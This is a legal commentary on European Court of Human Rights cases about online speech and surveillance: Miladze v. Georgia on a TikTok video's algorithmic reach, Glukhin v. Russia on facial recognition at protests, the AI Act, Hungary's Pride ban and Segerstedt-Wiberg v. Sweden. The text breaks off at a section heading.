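Miladze delivers food by scooter in Tbilisi and describes himself as a civil activist. On 5 December, after at least ten hours of work in the snow, he recorded a short video about the city's transport reform. He complained that officials in cars with tinted windows sped down the bus lanes while the police fined couriers for using them. This was a familiar grievance in Tbilisi, where people spoke of "Škoda-lanes" after the white cars that law-enforcement officers often drive. He also asked why the officials did not take the bus themselves. He warned viewers at the start that he would use obscene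 language, and he repeatedly told the mayor, city staff and the police to "go fuck your mothers".

Anyone could watch the video, and users shared it 600 times. Five days later the police charged him with disorderly conduct in a public place and with insulting law-enforcement officers. The Tbilisi City Court convicted him of both offences in March 2023 and fined him 2,000 lari (about 720 euros). The Court of Appeal dismissed the insult charge because he had insulted the police in general and not particular officers on duty. It reduced the fine to 500 lari (180 euros), the minimum for disorderly conduct.

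On 19 May 2026 the Chamber held unanimously that Georgia had not violated Article 10.

### The referral to the Grand Chamber

The Chamber's judgment is not final. On 21 September 2026 a panel of five judges referred the case to the Grand Chamber at Miladze's request, according to the Court's press release *Grand Chamber Panel's Decisions* (2026). A second release, *Miladze v. Georgia* (2026), gives 1 December as the deadline for states and others to ask to intervene. The Grand Chamber will decide the case afresh, so the Chamber's reasoning is not yet settled law.

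The Grand Chamber might decide the case without addressing the algorithm. Miladze argues that the ban on swearing in "public places" covers only physical places, and that Georgia has amended its law several times without extending the ban to the internet. The Chamber disagreed (§ 62) because Georgian courts had already treated social media as a public place, including in a 2020 decision about TikTok. If the Grand Chamber finds that this interpretation was not foreseeable, it can rule for Miladze on that ground alone, as the Court did for the opera blogger in Pătraşcu.

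De Naeyer (2026), in *'Am I Allowed to Rant?'*, interprets the Chamber's acceptance that TikTok is a public place as an implicit move away from Appleby. That is probably too hopeful, because a shopping mall can be a public place under a law against swearing while its owner still decides who may set up a stand there.

### What the Chamber said about TikTok

In § 70 the Chamber listed five things it examines when a state restricts expression on social media: the content of the statements, their context, their reach and potential impact, the reasoning of the national courts, and the proportionality of the sanction.

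The Chamber first considered the video's content. It accepted that the video was part of a public debate about transport, but found that large parts of it contained only abuse (§ 71). It saw no satire or stylistic purpose in the swearing (§ 74), and left it largely to the Georgian courts to judge how offensive the words were in Georgian (§ 73).

In § 75, the Chamber considered the video's reach. Miladze had chosen a platform "characterised by rapid algorithmic amplification and particularly high youth engagement" and had not restricted who could watch. The video had spread widely within a short time. The Chamber concluded that the Georgian courts could treat the scale and speed of its spread as making the insults more harmful.

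Miladze had argued that people choose what to watch online, and that he had warned them. The Chamber replied that the warning did not impose an age limit or keep the video out of "non-voluntary algorithmic feeds", by which it meant TikTok's "For You" feed, where videos play without the user asking for them. This is a fair answer to the claim that every viewer chose the video, but it does not fully answer the argument about the warning, since an unwilling viewer could still swipe away before the first insult. The Chamber's point is stronger for children, because such a warning would make some of them want to watch.

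It is unclear how much the video's reach affected the result. Law and Pluralism, a University of Milano-Bicocca website, describes the unrestricted publication on TikTok as having had "a decisive impact". The Court's news item, *Judgment concerning Georgia* (2026), also mentions the potential effect on young people. But in § 78 the Chamber listed the "extensive dissemination" alongside the aggressive language, the careful national judgments and the small fine, without ranking them. It had already said that degrading attacks on identifiable people may fall outside the protection of Article 10, so Miladze might have lost even if the video had been viewed only 500 times.

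### The objections about the swearing

Both main critics think the Chamber made a mistake before it considered the algorithm. In *The Politics of Provocation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Gionata Bouché argues that the Chamber artificially separated Miladze's political message from the anger with which he expressed it. The Court has protected people who called a police chief "scum" and a politician an "idiot". In Peradze and Others v. Georgia (2022), it also protected protesters who used an obscene slogan against a construction project.

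The Chamber distinguished Peradze because the slogan in that case did not target an identifiable person, whereas Miladze had insulted "specific public officials" (§ 72). That description fits the mayor, but it fits the police less well, since the Georgian Court of Appeal had acquitted Miladze of the second charge because he had no particular officers in mind.

De Naeyer adds that the Court used to be more lenient with spoken words than with written ones, because a speaker has less time to reconsider. The courier, tired and talking into his phone, was in a similar position to a speaker, although he had to press a button to publish the video. The Chamber did not discuss whether he had spoken spontaneously.

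### What evidence did the Court have?

The Chamber cited no evidence about how TikTok's recommender system works. It gave no source for its description of the platform in § 75, and it did not refer to an expert, a study or information from the company. The passages it quoted from the Georgian judgments discuss the speed of social media, the size of the audience and the presence of minors, but not how TikTok ranks videos.

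The government pointed out that the view count came from Miladze himself (§ 56). It also treated 100,000 views as 100,000 viewers, although the same person can watch a video more than once.

The number of views does not show how people found the video. Some may have followed Miladze's account or received a link, and others must have come across it in their feeds. If the 600 shares had produced all the views, each share would have had to bring in about 167, so the feed probably produced many of them. But the judgment does not give his number of followers or the date of the count. Miladze said the case attracted significant media coverage in Georgia, and if the count came after that coverage began, the prosecution may have enlarged the audience.

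The evidence about children is just as thin. McGonagle (2026), in *European Court of Human Rights*, notes that the Court referred to minors' use of TikTok in general but did not mention any minors having watched this video. Some probably had, since TikTok is popular with them. That supports a finding of risk but is weak evidence of how serious the harm was.

Better evidence should be available in a future case. A platform can usually tell how many views came from recommendations and how long people watched, which would show whether viewers left during the warning. A national court could ask the platform for these figures, or the speaker could produce those available in their account. TikTok's reasons for recommending the video would be harder to obtain, but a court may not need them to work out who saw it.

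### Should a speaker answer for the algorithm's choices?

A speaker chooses the words and the settings, but the platform's software then determines how widely the video is recommended. Suppose 100 people post similar rants, and 99 of the videos get 500 views each while one gets 100,000. When posting, each person could have expected roughly the average, about 1,500 views. If only the person with 100,000 views ends up in court, the judges will see an audience almost 70 times as large as that person had reason to expect.

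Bouché objects that Miladze effectively had to answer for "algorithmic amplification, audience vulnerability" and TikTok's whole environment as well as his own words. De Naeyer similarly argues that the Court held an individual user responsible for problems in the platform's design. If a platform recommends angry videos because people keep watching them, it earns money from the audience that a court then counts against the speaker.

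A government can deal with that problem by regulating the company. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that the EU told TikTok on 6 November 2026 to change its "For You" feed. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, faces a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover unless it resolves the issue, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). Georgia is outside the EU, but nothing in the Convention prevents it from passing its own rules on recommender systems. The Court had said in Google v. Russia that a platform's duties may grow with its reach.

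There is still a decent case for counting reach against the speaker. Miladze posted publicly on a platform known for making unknown people's videos popular, and as an activist he presumably wanted an audience. A newspaper columnist does not control how many people buy the paper either, yet it is uncontroversial for a court to consider the paper's circulation. Each new viewer also made the insult to the mayor more public, regardless of how that viewer found it. A reader commenting as "David" under De Naeyer's article called the judgment a fairly orthodox proportionality analysis. This is true of its treatment of reach, which the Court had been considering for years.

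The comparison with a columnist is only partly apt, because a newspaper's circulation is fairly stable and its writers know its approximate size. It would be fairer to base a punishment on the audience a speaker could foresee, and to use the actual audience when deciding whether to remove a post or how much to compensate a victim. The Chamber's phrase "reach and potential impact" is broad enough to allow this distinction, but the Chamber did not draw it.

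The Court could avoid the issue partly because Miladze received the minimum fine. The number of views helped to justify punishing him but did not increase the fine. A law that set fines by the number of views would raise the issue directly.

The Chamber also considered only the harm from the video's reach. The same 100,000 views spread a complaint about officials misusing bus lanes, the kind of criticism that Article 10 protects most strongly. Miladze could have kept the insults from spreading by making the video private, but then hardly anyone would have heard the complaint. The best answer to this objection is that he could have left out the swearing, but then the case depends on his language again and not on the algorithm.

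### A small fine and a video left online

The Chamber gave considerable weight to the fact that the authorities had not brought criminal proceedings against Miladze or imprisoned him for the video, and had not sought its removal or a restriction on his account (§ 77). He remained active on TikTok and Facebook and continued to criticise the government. The Chamber also thought that his acquittal on the second charge showed a "calibrated approach".

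Miladze had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that the authorities would have asked TikTok to remove the video if it really threatened public peace (§ 51). The argument has some force, because a fine does not stop children from seeing the video afterwards. But removing the video would also have removed his criticism of the bus lanes, which stayed available when he was fined for the swearing.

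De Naeyer nevertheless thinks removal would have been far less intrusive than a police interview and a court case. Many people facing that choice would probably agree. De Naeyer also counts Miladze's two days in detention, which followed a confrontation with the officers who came to deliver his summons, as part of the burden. The Georgian courts dealt with that incident separately and fined him another 720 euros for insulting an officer. His complaint in Strasbourg concerned only the conviction for the video. The detention is relevant to how an ordinary user would experience such a case, but the Chamber had good reason not to treat it as part of the penalty.

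A small fine can also deter people other than the person fined. De Naeyer criticises the Chamber for considering only whether Miladze himself had fallen silent, while David replies that the article assumes a wider chilling effect without demonstrating one. The Caucasus news site Caucasian Knot reports that critical statements about the authorities have become grounds for administrative proceedings in Georgia, mainly to protect officials and politicians (*Main points about persecution in Georgia for insults on social media*). It also reports that a Georgian judge has asked the Constitutional Court to review the provision on insulting public officials because it stifles criticism of them (*The judge from Kutaisi questioned the constitutionality of the article*). These reports do not show how many people have stopped posting, but they suggest that the Grand Chamber should consider how often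 Georgia imposes such fines as well as the size of this one.

### When a small audience helps

The Court had counted a comment's limited reach in the speaker's favour in Savva Terentyev v. Russia (2018). After the police raided a local newspaper, Terentyev commented on an acquaintance's blog that it would be great to burn police officers in an oven on the main square of every Russian city. The Russian courts gave him a one-year suspended prison sentence. The Court found a violation of Article 10, and Voorhoof (2018) describes the protection it gave his insults as very high.

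The comment was at least as harsh as anything Miladze said, but few people had read it. According to the extract in CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, the Court said that a statement with a small readership does not have the same potential impact as one on a popular page. The Court therefore considered it essential to determine how far an online statement had spread. The Russian courts had found only that the acquaintance's blog was more popular than Terentyev's own.

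The Chamber in Miladze cited this case as a contrast. By the same standard, though, a court that relies on a large audience should also establish its size. A single view count meets that requirement only slightly better than the Russian courts' comparison of two blogs.

A small following also helped the Instagram user's case in Avagyan v. Russia (2025), because it made her claim about COVID-19 less likely to cause panic.

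The Russian courts convicted Kilin of public calls to ethnic violence for sharing racist material with a small group on a social network. In *Case of Kilin v. Russia* (2021), the Court found a violation of his right to a public hearing under Article 6, but no violation of Article 10. The group's small size did not change the Article 10 finding, because sharing such material among like-minded people can reinforce their views without exposing them to criticism. Voorhoof (2022), in *European Court of Human Rights*, calls *Kilin* one of the rare cases in which the Court examined a free speech complaint against Russia and found no violation.

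These results are easier to reconcile when we consider what harm the state was trying to prevent. A rumour needs many readers to cause a public panic, while a call to violence may need only one. An insult falls in between, because it can hurt a person even if few others hear it, but public humiliation grows with the audience. National courts can therefore conclude little from the number of views alone, and they should explain why reach matters to the particular harm they fear.

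### Bradshaw: disinformation and elections

The Court has also considered whether a state must act when false information spreads widely. In Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom (2025), three members of parliament complained that the government had not responded properly to reports of Russian interference in British elections. They relied on Article 3 of Protocol No. 1, the right to free elections, so the judgment is not a ruling on freedom of expression.

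The Registry of the European Court of Human Rights cites the case in its 2026 paper on media pluralism for the point that social media let hostile actors spread disinformation "at a scale and with a speed never seen before". Disinformation here means false information shared in order to cause harm, as distinct from misinformation, which is shared without that intent.

The Court held that states should not remain passive when they have evidence of a threat to their elections, but gave them a wide margin of appreciation in choosing how to respond. It found no violation. The government's first response had shortcomings, but independent investigations had followed, and parliament had passed new laws on elections, national security and online safety. The Court did not consider any remaining failures serious enough to destroy the essence of the right to free elections.

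The duty is therefore quite undemanding, and the Court did not require the United Kingdom to regulate recommender systems. A state that wants to regulate them can cite Bradshaw as evidence that it is addressing a real danger. If its law made platforms demote or remove posts, the state would still have to justify that law under Article 10, and the Court acknowledged in Bradshaw that measures against disinformation can turn into censorship.

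Rules against fake accounts and hidden foreign funding would be easier to defend, because a regulator can enforce them without deciding which political claims are true. They would also not restrict people like Miladze. The size of his audience did not make him a hostile actor, and he spoke under his own name about streets he rode through every day.

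## Glukhin v. Russia: facial recognition used on a protester

In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), a Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Russia had breached Article 10 by punishing Nikolay Glukhin for a one-man protest, and Article 8 by using facial recognition to identify and catch him. Unlike Irakli Miladze, who posted his video under his own name, Glukhin appeared in pictures on a public Telegram channel that gave no clue to his identity. The Moscow police still found out who he was and where he lived in less than two days.

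### From a Telegram channel to an arrest

In August 2019 the Russian authorities charged an activist, Konstantin Kotov, with repeatedly breaking the rules on public events. On 23 August Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Kotov. It held a banner saying that Kotov faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests.

The anti-extremism unit of the underground police found photographs and a video of the protest on Telegram while monitoring the internet. Officers took screenshots, identified the station in the video, and collected camera footage from that station and another. In a report of 26 August, police stated that "operational-search activities" had revealed the protester's name and home address, but they did not explain what those activities were.

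On the morning of 30 August the police went to Glukhin's home while he was out. About an hour later they arrested him at an underground station. He said the officers told him that facial recognition cameras in the underground had identified him. Three days after the arrest, the unit asked for another twenty minutes of footage from 22 cameras at a third station.

Russian law required notice of a solo demonstration only if the demonstrator used a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court decided that the cardboard figure was such an object because it had a prop to hold it up. The court fined Glukhin 20,000 roubles (about 283 euros), the maximum for this offence. The appeal court held that it was irrelevant whether the protest had been peaceful.

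### Proving what the police had not written down

Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition. None of the police reports mentioned it, and Russian law did not require officers to record its use or to tell the person concerned. The Strasbourg Court asked the Russian government whether the police had used it, and the government neither confirmed nor denied that they had.

The Court accepted Glukhin's claim that the police had used facial recognition to identify him from the Telegram pictures. Nothing in the pictures named him, the police identified him very quickly, and the government offered no other explanation of how they had done it. The Russian courts had dismissed his complaint about the police methods without examining it properly.

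The Court also relied on a 2022 report by OVD-Info, a Russian human rights media project, about the use of cameras against protesters. OVD-Info had found that police hardly ever mentioned facial recognition in their files. They typically referred to "operational-search activities", as they did in Glukhin's file, or wrote only that an officer had "identified" somebody.

The evidence about the arrest was weaker. It consisted of what the officers had allegedly said and the government's reliance on a decree requiring stations to have cameras that could identify "target persons". The Court thought citing this decree could be an implicit admission. But the police already knew Glukhin's address and some of the stations he used, so they might have caught him by waiting for him. The government could have said so, since it submitted a defence before it stopped communicating with the Court in March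 2022.

Cocito (2024) praises the Court's approach in *Glukhin v. Russia* of siding with applicants who struggle to show that the police have targeted them. The approach also gives states a reason to keep records, because police who log every search can produce the log if wrongly accused of using facial recognition. Without a log, they can offer little more than a denial.

However, the Court accepted the allegation only "in the particular circumstances of the case", and Glukhin could cite his arrest as evidence. A protester whom the police identify but take no action against may never have reason to suspect that they were identified. A government could also give a specific alternative explanation, which Russia did not, such as a tip-off from a colleague who recognised the man in the video. The Court did not say how it would assess such an explanation.

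### Two violations and no ruling on Article 11

The Court found that Glukhin's arrest and fine violated Article 10. He was expressing an opinion on a matter of public interest, which states have little room to restrict. The Court doubted that he could have foreseen how the Russian courts would classify a cardboard figure, but it based its decision on whether the interference was necessary. He had not blocked anyone's way, damaged anything or used violence, and his only offence was failing to notify the authorities of his demonstration. The Russian courts had considered only the need to punish unlawful conduct.

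The Court did not rely on facial recognition in finding a violation of Article 10. Russia would have violated Article 10 in the same way if a neighbour had recognised Glukhin on Telegram and called the police.

The Court considered the use of facial recognition under Article 8. It held that the police had interfered with Glukhin's private life by processing his personal data, although he had been in a public place and wanted people to see his protest. It accepted that the Police Act and the Code of Administrative Offences gave the processing some basis in Russian law. The law on operational-search activities did not, because it covered only crimes and Glukhin's offence was administrative.

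The Court then found that the use of facial recognition was not necessary in a democratic society, partly because using it to identify and arrest peaceful protesters "could have a chilling effect" on freedom of expression and assembly. The Court did not point to anyone whom the cameras had deterred, but ARTICLE 19, an intervener in the case, had warned of this effect, and so had the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights in a 2020 report that the Court quoted.

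Glukhin also complained under Article 11 about his conviction. The Court examined that complaint under Article 10, as it usually does for solo demonstrators. It therefore made no finding that facial recognition violates freedom of assembly, and its remark about a chilling effect is part of its reasoning on private life.

The two violations are still connected, because when the Court assessed whether facial recognition had been necessary, it recalled that the proceedings against Glukhin had already breached his freedom of expression. If a state should not be punishing someone, it can hardly have a pressing need to find them with intrusive technology. *Glukhin* is therefore most useful to protesters who have a good case against the underlying offence. It is less certain how the Court would rule if the state could legitimately fine the protester.

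### The safeguards and the stricter standard for live use

Russian law allowed the authorities to process biometric data without consent "in connection with the administration of justice". The Court thought that this appeared to cover any court proceedings whatsoever. It had "strong doubts" that the law was good enough, and called detailed rules and strong safeguards essential. Taking together what it found missing in Russia and the general principles on police data that it repeated, a law on facial recognition should settle:

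- the situations and purposes for which the police can use it, and the people they can look for;
- the treatment of sensitive data, including data that reveals political opinions;
- the procedure for authorising its use, and the body that supervises it;
- how the police examine, use and store the data, how long they keep it, who else can see it and when they destroy it;
- the remedies available to the people affected.

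This list has gaps. Glukhin had complained that no judge authorised the measures, but the Court referred only to "authorisation procedures", without saying that a judge must be involved. It also did not require the police to log each search, even though the lack of a log had caused trouble in this case. It set no standard of accuracy, although the Council of Europe guidelines it quoted recommend that the law specify how reliable the algorithm must be.

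The Court required a high level of justification for all the facial recognition used on Glukhin and "the highest level" for live use, where the need for safeguards is also greater. It explained this only by referring to the Council of Europe's guidelines, which suggest a possible moratorium on live facial recognition in public places. The likely reason is that an officer who searches for a face from a Telegram picture is looking for one person, whereas a live camera has to scan everybody who walks past. By September 2020 Moscow had about 175,000 cameras equipped to do this.

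The Court found neither use of facial recognition justified. Even the search based on the Telegram pictures did not meet a "pressing social need", mainly because the offence was minor and the protest was peaceful. The Court therefore did not have to decide how much more justification a live search needs.

The Court decided the case on necessity, so Russia would have lost even with a better statute. Even if parliament had named the offence, required a judge's approval and limited storage to a week, the police would still have used highly intrusive technology to catch a protester who had carried a cardboard figure.

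### A ban on facial recognition at protests?

As Cocito emphasises, the Court clearly did not hold facial recognition incompatible with human rights as such. It wrote that fighting crime depends to a great extent on modern methods of identification, and that it was considering only whether the processing of Glukhin's data was justified. Cocito regards this as a missed opportunity, but reports that ARTICLE 19, which wants states to stop using the technology, still called the judgment "groundbreaking".

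Cocito goes further and suggests that the Court's silence may mean that fundamental rights provide no grounds for prohibiting live facial recognition. That does not follow, because the Court expressly declined to answer the general question rather than deciding it in favour of the police.

The judgment also offers some support for a near-ban on facial recognition at protests. In its conclusion, the Court wrote that using facial recognition "in the context of the applicant's exercising his Convention right to freedom of expression" was incompatible with the values of a democratic society governed by the rule of law. Read on its own, that sentence could protect almost any protester. It would bring the Court close to the position of the UN High Commissioner, who recommended that states never use the technology to identify peaceful participants in an assembly.

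The near-ban reading is persuasive for people like Glukhin, who protest peacefully and have broken only a rule about notice, but much weaker for somebody who throws a petrol bomb. The Court repeatedly mentioned that Glukhin had not obstructed traffic, damaged property or used violence, so such conduct would presumably matter. Even the UN report accepts that the police may use existing recordings to identify people suspected of serious crimes.

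Sitting down in the road is a more difficult case. It is peaceful, but it deliberately disrupts traffic, and the Court gives states more latitude to punish it, so a proportionate fine might be compatible with Articles 10 and 11. Even then, the police would not necessarily be allowed to use facial recognition to identify the protester, because the Court also considers how serious the offence is, and in most countries this one is minor.

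### The AI Act's rules on biometric identification

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more specific. Since 2 February 2025 it has prohibited the police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. They can use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to somebody's life or safety; and to find suspects in certain serious crimes, including murder and rape. A member state must pass its own law before its police can rely on any of these exceptions.

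The Act does not prohibit searching stored images later. It classifies the systems used for this as high-risk and regulates them under provisions that take effect after the ban.

| | Live, under the AI Act | Retrospective, under the AI Act | *Glukhin* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | A listed crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, unless another exception applies | A specific criminal offence, when searching for a suspect | The Court weighs its nature and gravity |
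| Approval | A court or independent authority, beforehand; in an emergency, the police must ask within 24 hours | A court or administrative authority; the police must ask within 48 hours | The law needs an authorisation procedure, of no specified kind |
| Main gap | Each state decides whether to allow the exceptions | No approval needed to identify a potential suspect for the first time from objective facts linked to the offence | No general ruling on the technology |

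Under these rules, the live search for Glukhin would have been illegal, because failing to give notice of a protest is not on the list of crimes. The search based on the Telegram pictures would not have needed approval under the Act, because it was a first identification of a suspect. It would still have been illegal because his offence was not a crime, but a government could try to solve that problem by making it one. Reclassifying the offence would achieve much less under the Convention, since the Court looks at what the person did.

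The Act also forbids AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or camera footage. OVD-Info reported that the Russian police used photographs from social networks. Another prohibition covers systems that use people's biometric data to infer their political opinions or sexual orientation. But identifying someone at a Pride march requires no such inference, and the fact that they were there may still reveal their opinions or orientation.

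### Hungary's rules for banned assemblies

Hungary became the obvious test of these rules. The European Parliament briefing *Hungary's Pride ban* (EPRS, 2025) explains that on 18 March 2025 the Hungarian parliament restricted assemblies by linking the assembly law to a 2021 law that prohibited showing homosexuality or gender change to children. The police used the new provision to ban Budapest Pride. Taking part in a banned march became an infraction, an offence less serious than a crime, and the police could use facial recognition to identify participants.

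The European Commission would not immediately say whether this was legal. According to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*, a spokesperson said it depended on whether the police used real-time or retrospective software. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped create the AI Act, thought the law appeared to allow real-time surveillance at Pride and that this was clearly prohibited.

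Civil society groups agreed with Benifei. *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary*, by the digital rights network EDRi, argues that the police could film participants, identify them automatically and investigate them on the spot, which amounts to real-time identification. ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* adds that Hungary cannot escape EU law by calling attendance an infraction. If the identification is in real time, that label weakens Hungary's position, because the exception for suspects covers only serious crimes.

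The Commission's distinction matters much less before the Strasbourg Court. The Court found that even the retrospective search for Glukhin was unjustified, so a Hungarian marcher could rely on the judgment without proving how quickly the software worked. The marcher might also find it easier to show that the police had used facial recognition, since Hungarian law openly allowed it for this purpose.

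The Court criticised Russian law for allowing the authorities to process biometric data for any offence, however trivial. Hungary's law has the same defect, although Hungary could argue that it was clearer than Russia's. HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reports that the 2025 amendment let the Hungarian police use automated facial recognition for every kind of infraction, including jaywalking, as EDRi points out.

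The ban itself would probably also fail under Article 11. In Alekseyev v. Russia (2010), the Court found that Moscow's repeated bans on Pride marches violated that article. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Legislative bullying of protesters* argues from the Court's case law that protecting children does not justify restricting assemblies for the rights of sexual minorities. The Hungarian Supreme Court's refusal to check the law against the Convention hurts the government's position, because the Strasbourg Court expects national courts to weigh the rights involved. If the ban was unjustified, the argument against using facial recognition to enforce it is even stronger, as it was for Glukhin.

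### A record crowd and the chilling effect

ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* estimates that a record 200,000 to 300,000 people joined the march in Budapest in June 2025, despite the threat of facial recognition. The organisers put the figure at 350,000 to 400,000. Robson (2026) notes in *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures* that the police did not intervene.

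This turnout shows that a ban can provoke people into marching. But facial recognition may still have deterred those with most to lose from being identified, such as people who had not told their families or employers about their sexuality.

The Budapest march was also unusually large, and the city's mayor held it as a municipal event. Many people may have expected the police to be reluctant to fine so many participants. Pride in Pécs, a smaller city in the south, had neither advantage. The police banned it on 5 September 2025, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban. Before the event, Amnesty International's *Banning the Rainbow* warned that participants ran a much higher risk of fines and facial recognition than in Budapest because the crowd would be smaller. The organiser, a private individual, risked imprisonment.

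The Court in *Glukhin* required only that the technology *could* have a chilling effect, so an applicant from Pécs would not have to present evidence from people who stayed away. Such evidence would still help, because it would give the Court a better basis for a finding under Article 11.

### What remains of the Hungarian rules

Viktor Orbán's party lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar's. On 21 April the EU's Court of Justice held that the provision on showing homosexuality and gender change to children violated EU law. Prosecutors then dropped the charges against Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, and the organiser of the Pécs march, Géza Buzás-Hábel. Human Rights Watch's *Hungarian Prosecutors Drop Pride-Related Charges* (2026) dates the announcement to 4 June.

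The police allowed Budapest Pride to go ahead on 27 June 2026, although the provision they had used to ban it a year earlier was still in force. *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (Czene, 2026) quotes Szabolcs Hegyi, a lawyer at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, who regretted that the police had not explained the change. They could have said that the EU ruling had made the ban unenforceable. Because they gave no explanation, Hegyi suspected that they had simply followed the wishes of whichever government was in power.

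On 13 October Hungary's parliament removed the references to sexual orientation and gender identity from the child protection law. Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026) reports that human rights advocates welcomed the vote but wanted a review of other discriminatory provisions. The amendment removes much of the substance of the ban on Pride marches, because the assembly law refers to the child protection law.

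It does not have the same effect on facial recognition. The police power covered infractions of every kind, so it did not depend on the ban on Pride. Unless parliament also changes the law on facial recognition, someone who attends a march banned for an unrelated reason could still face an automated search. In June, six organisations asked parliament to restore the earlier version of that law and then consult the public on which offences are serious enough to justify facial recognition. The Strasbourg Court asked the same question about Glukhin's offence, but a legislature is better placed to answer it in advance.

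There seem to be no reports of a Strasbourg application about the Hungarian rule on facial recognition. A test case is less likely now that the prosecutions have ended, because the people with the clearest grievances have less to complain about. The ban on the Pécs march would still be an interference with freedom of assembly, whatever happened to the charges.

### Scanning everyone to find a few

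British police generally use live facial recognition differently from the way the Moscow authorities used it on Glukhin. They put cameras in a street for a few hours, compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and delete the data of those who do not match. They are bound by the Convention but not by the AI Act.

In the leading British case, which began before *Glukhin*, the Cardiff civil liberties campaigner Ed Bridges complained that South Wales Police had scanned the crowd at a 2018 protest against an arms fair. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales found a violation of Article 8 because the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. But it did not accept that the scanning was disproportionate. Police forces with tighter rules could therefore continue scanning crowds, and several have done so.

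The Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition in central London on the day of the coronation in May 2023, when republicans were protesting nearby. The force said it was not looking for activists. Police forces in England and Wales have relied on their general powers, data protection law and official guidance to use the technology, without a dedicated statute. In December 2025 the British government opened a consultation on a specific legal framework.

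*Glukhin* gives British protesters a good argument against a watchlist of peaceful activists. It is less helpful against a watchlist of people wanted for violent crimes, even if the camera is at the entrance to a demonstration, because the police would have a serious reason to look for those people. Everyone else in the crowd would still have to be scanned to attend, however briefly the system kept their data.

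The Court has not decided whether scanning a person who matches nobody on the list is an interference. In *Glukhin* it repeated its earlier view that watching a public place through a camera that does not record is not in itself an interference. But it also quoted guidelines in which the European Data Protection Board, the EU body of privacy regulators, says that a biometric scan is an interference even if the system finds no match and deletes the data immediately.

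The Board's view is more convincing, because the software measures every face and checks it against a list of names, which an officer watching a screen cannot do. A protester cannot know beforehand who is on the list or whether the software will make a mistake, so the deterrent effect does not depend on an actual match.

Another Russian case raises this question more directly. The activist Alyona Popova and the opposition politician Vladimir Milov applied to the Court in 2020 over an authorised rally in Moscow, where everyone who wanted to attend had to walk past facial recognition cameras that the police had placed at the entrances. No judgment seems to have been reported, but the Court can still decide the case because the events took place in 2019.

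## Segerstedt-Wiberg v. Sweden: files on political activity and association

In *Segerstedt-Wiberg and Others v. Sweden* (2006), a Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held that Sweden had violated four people's freedom of expression and association merely by keeping old notes on their politics. The judgment is therefore useful to anyone who wants to challenge a political database under Article 11 as well as Article 8. The Court did not go as far in Glukhin's case seventeen years later, when it warned that facial recognition could deter people from assembling but made no finding under Article 11.

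### What Article 11 protects

Under Article 11, an assembly can be a march, a sit-in, a flash mob or a meeting in a private café, and it does not have to be political. The European Court of Human Rights explains in its 2023 guide that participants must share a purpose, so people queuing to enter a public building do not count. Article 11 does not protect organisers with violent intentions, but it still protects a peaceful marcher even if others throw stones.

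Associations usually last longer than assemblies. They include trade unions, which Article 11 mentions by name, as well as political parties, religious and minority organisations, and campaign groups.

People may fear how a police file will be used later, even though the file itself does not stop them from joining a party. Torsten Leander lost his job at Sweden's Naval Museum after a security check, and the Court ruled against him in 1987. According to Statewatch's *Sweden*, he was on file merely because of his political opinions. In 1997 the Swedish government admitted that he had never been a security risk and paid him 400,000 kronor for his wrongful dismissal. His case gave those who had followed it good reason to hesitate before joining a radical party.

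### What the Swedish security police kept

Sweden abolished absolute secrecy for its security police register in April 1999, and five people then obtained parts of their files.

| Applicant | What the police had kept | Did the Court accept the storage? |
|---|---|---|
| Ingrid Segerstedt-Wiberg, former Liberal member of parliament | Material on letter bombs sent to her and others in 1990 | Yes |
| Per Nygren, journalist | A report that he had "probably" attended a political meeting in Warsaw in 1967 | No |
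| Staffan Ehnebom, engineer | A note from 1979 on his membership of a revolutionary communist party, the KPML(r) | No |
| Bengt Frejd, chairman of a sports club | Notes on his role in the same party, and 57 pages mostly about sport | No |
| Herman Schmid, member of the European Parliament | Entries from 1963 to 1975, mostly on the peace movement and student politics | No |

Some of this was trivial. Frejd's file included a list of participants at a handball league's spring meeting and an appeal by Gothenburg's sports clubs for cheaper playing fields. But Ehnebom, who worked for Ericsson, believed the note on him was why the defence procurement agency had demanded his removal from his post.

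The Court accepted that Swedish law was clear enough. The police could register people for "special reasons", a broad phrase, but the constitution and the Police Data Act prohibited entries based only on someone's political opinions. The Court then asked whether, from 1999 onwards, the police still had good reason to keep the material. It did not decide whether they should have opened the files.

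The Swedish authorities had good reason to keep the material on the letter bombs, partly for Segerstedt-Wiberg's own protection. Nygren's trip to Warsaw was too old and too harmless to justify keeping a record of it. Schmid's case was harder because, according to a 1969 entry, he had recommended guerrilla tactics and, if necessary, violence at demonstrations. He denied this and pointed out that he had gone to prison three times as a conscientious objector. The Court did not settle the dispute. It held that even if the entry was relevant to national security, this was not a sufficient reason to keep storing it thirty years later.

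The programme of Ehnebom and Frejd's party affirmed the principle of armed opposition. The Court borrowed a test from its Article 11 cases on banning political parties, which requires judges to compare a party's programme with what its leaders do and say. Sweden had produced only the programme, although the party had existed for almost thirty years. A watchlist that included every member of an organisation because of one text on its website would probably fail this test.

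### The step from Article 8 to Articles 10 and 11

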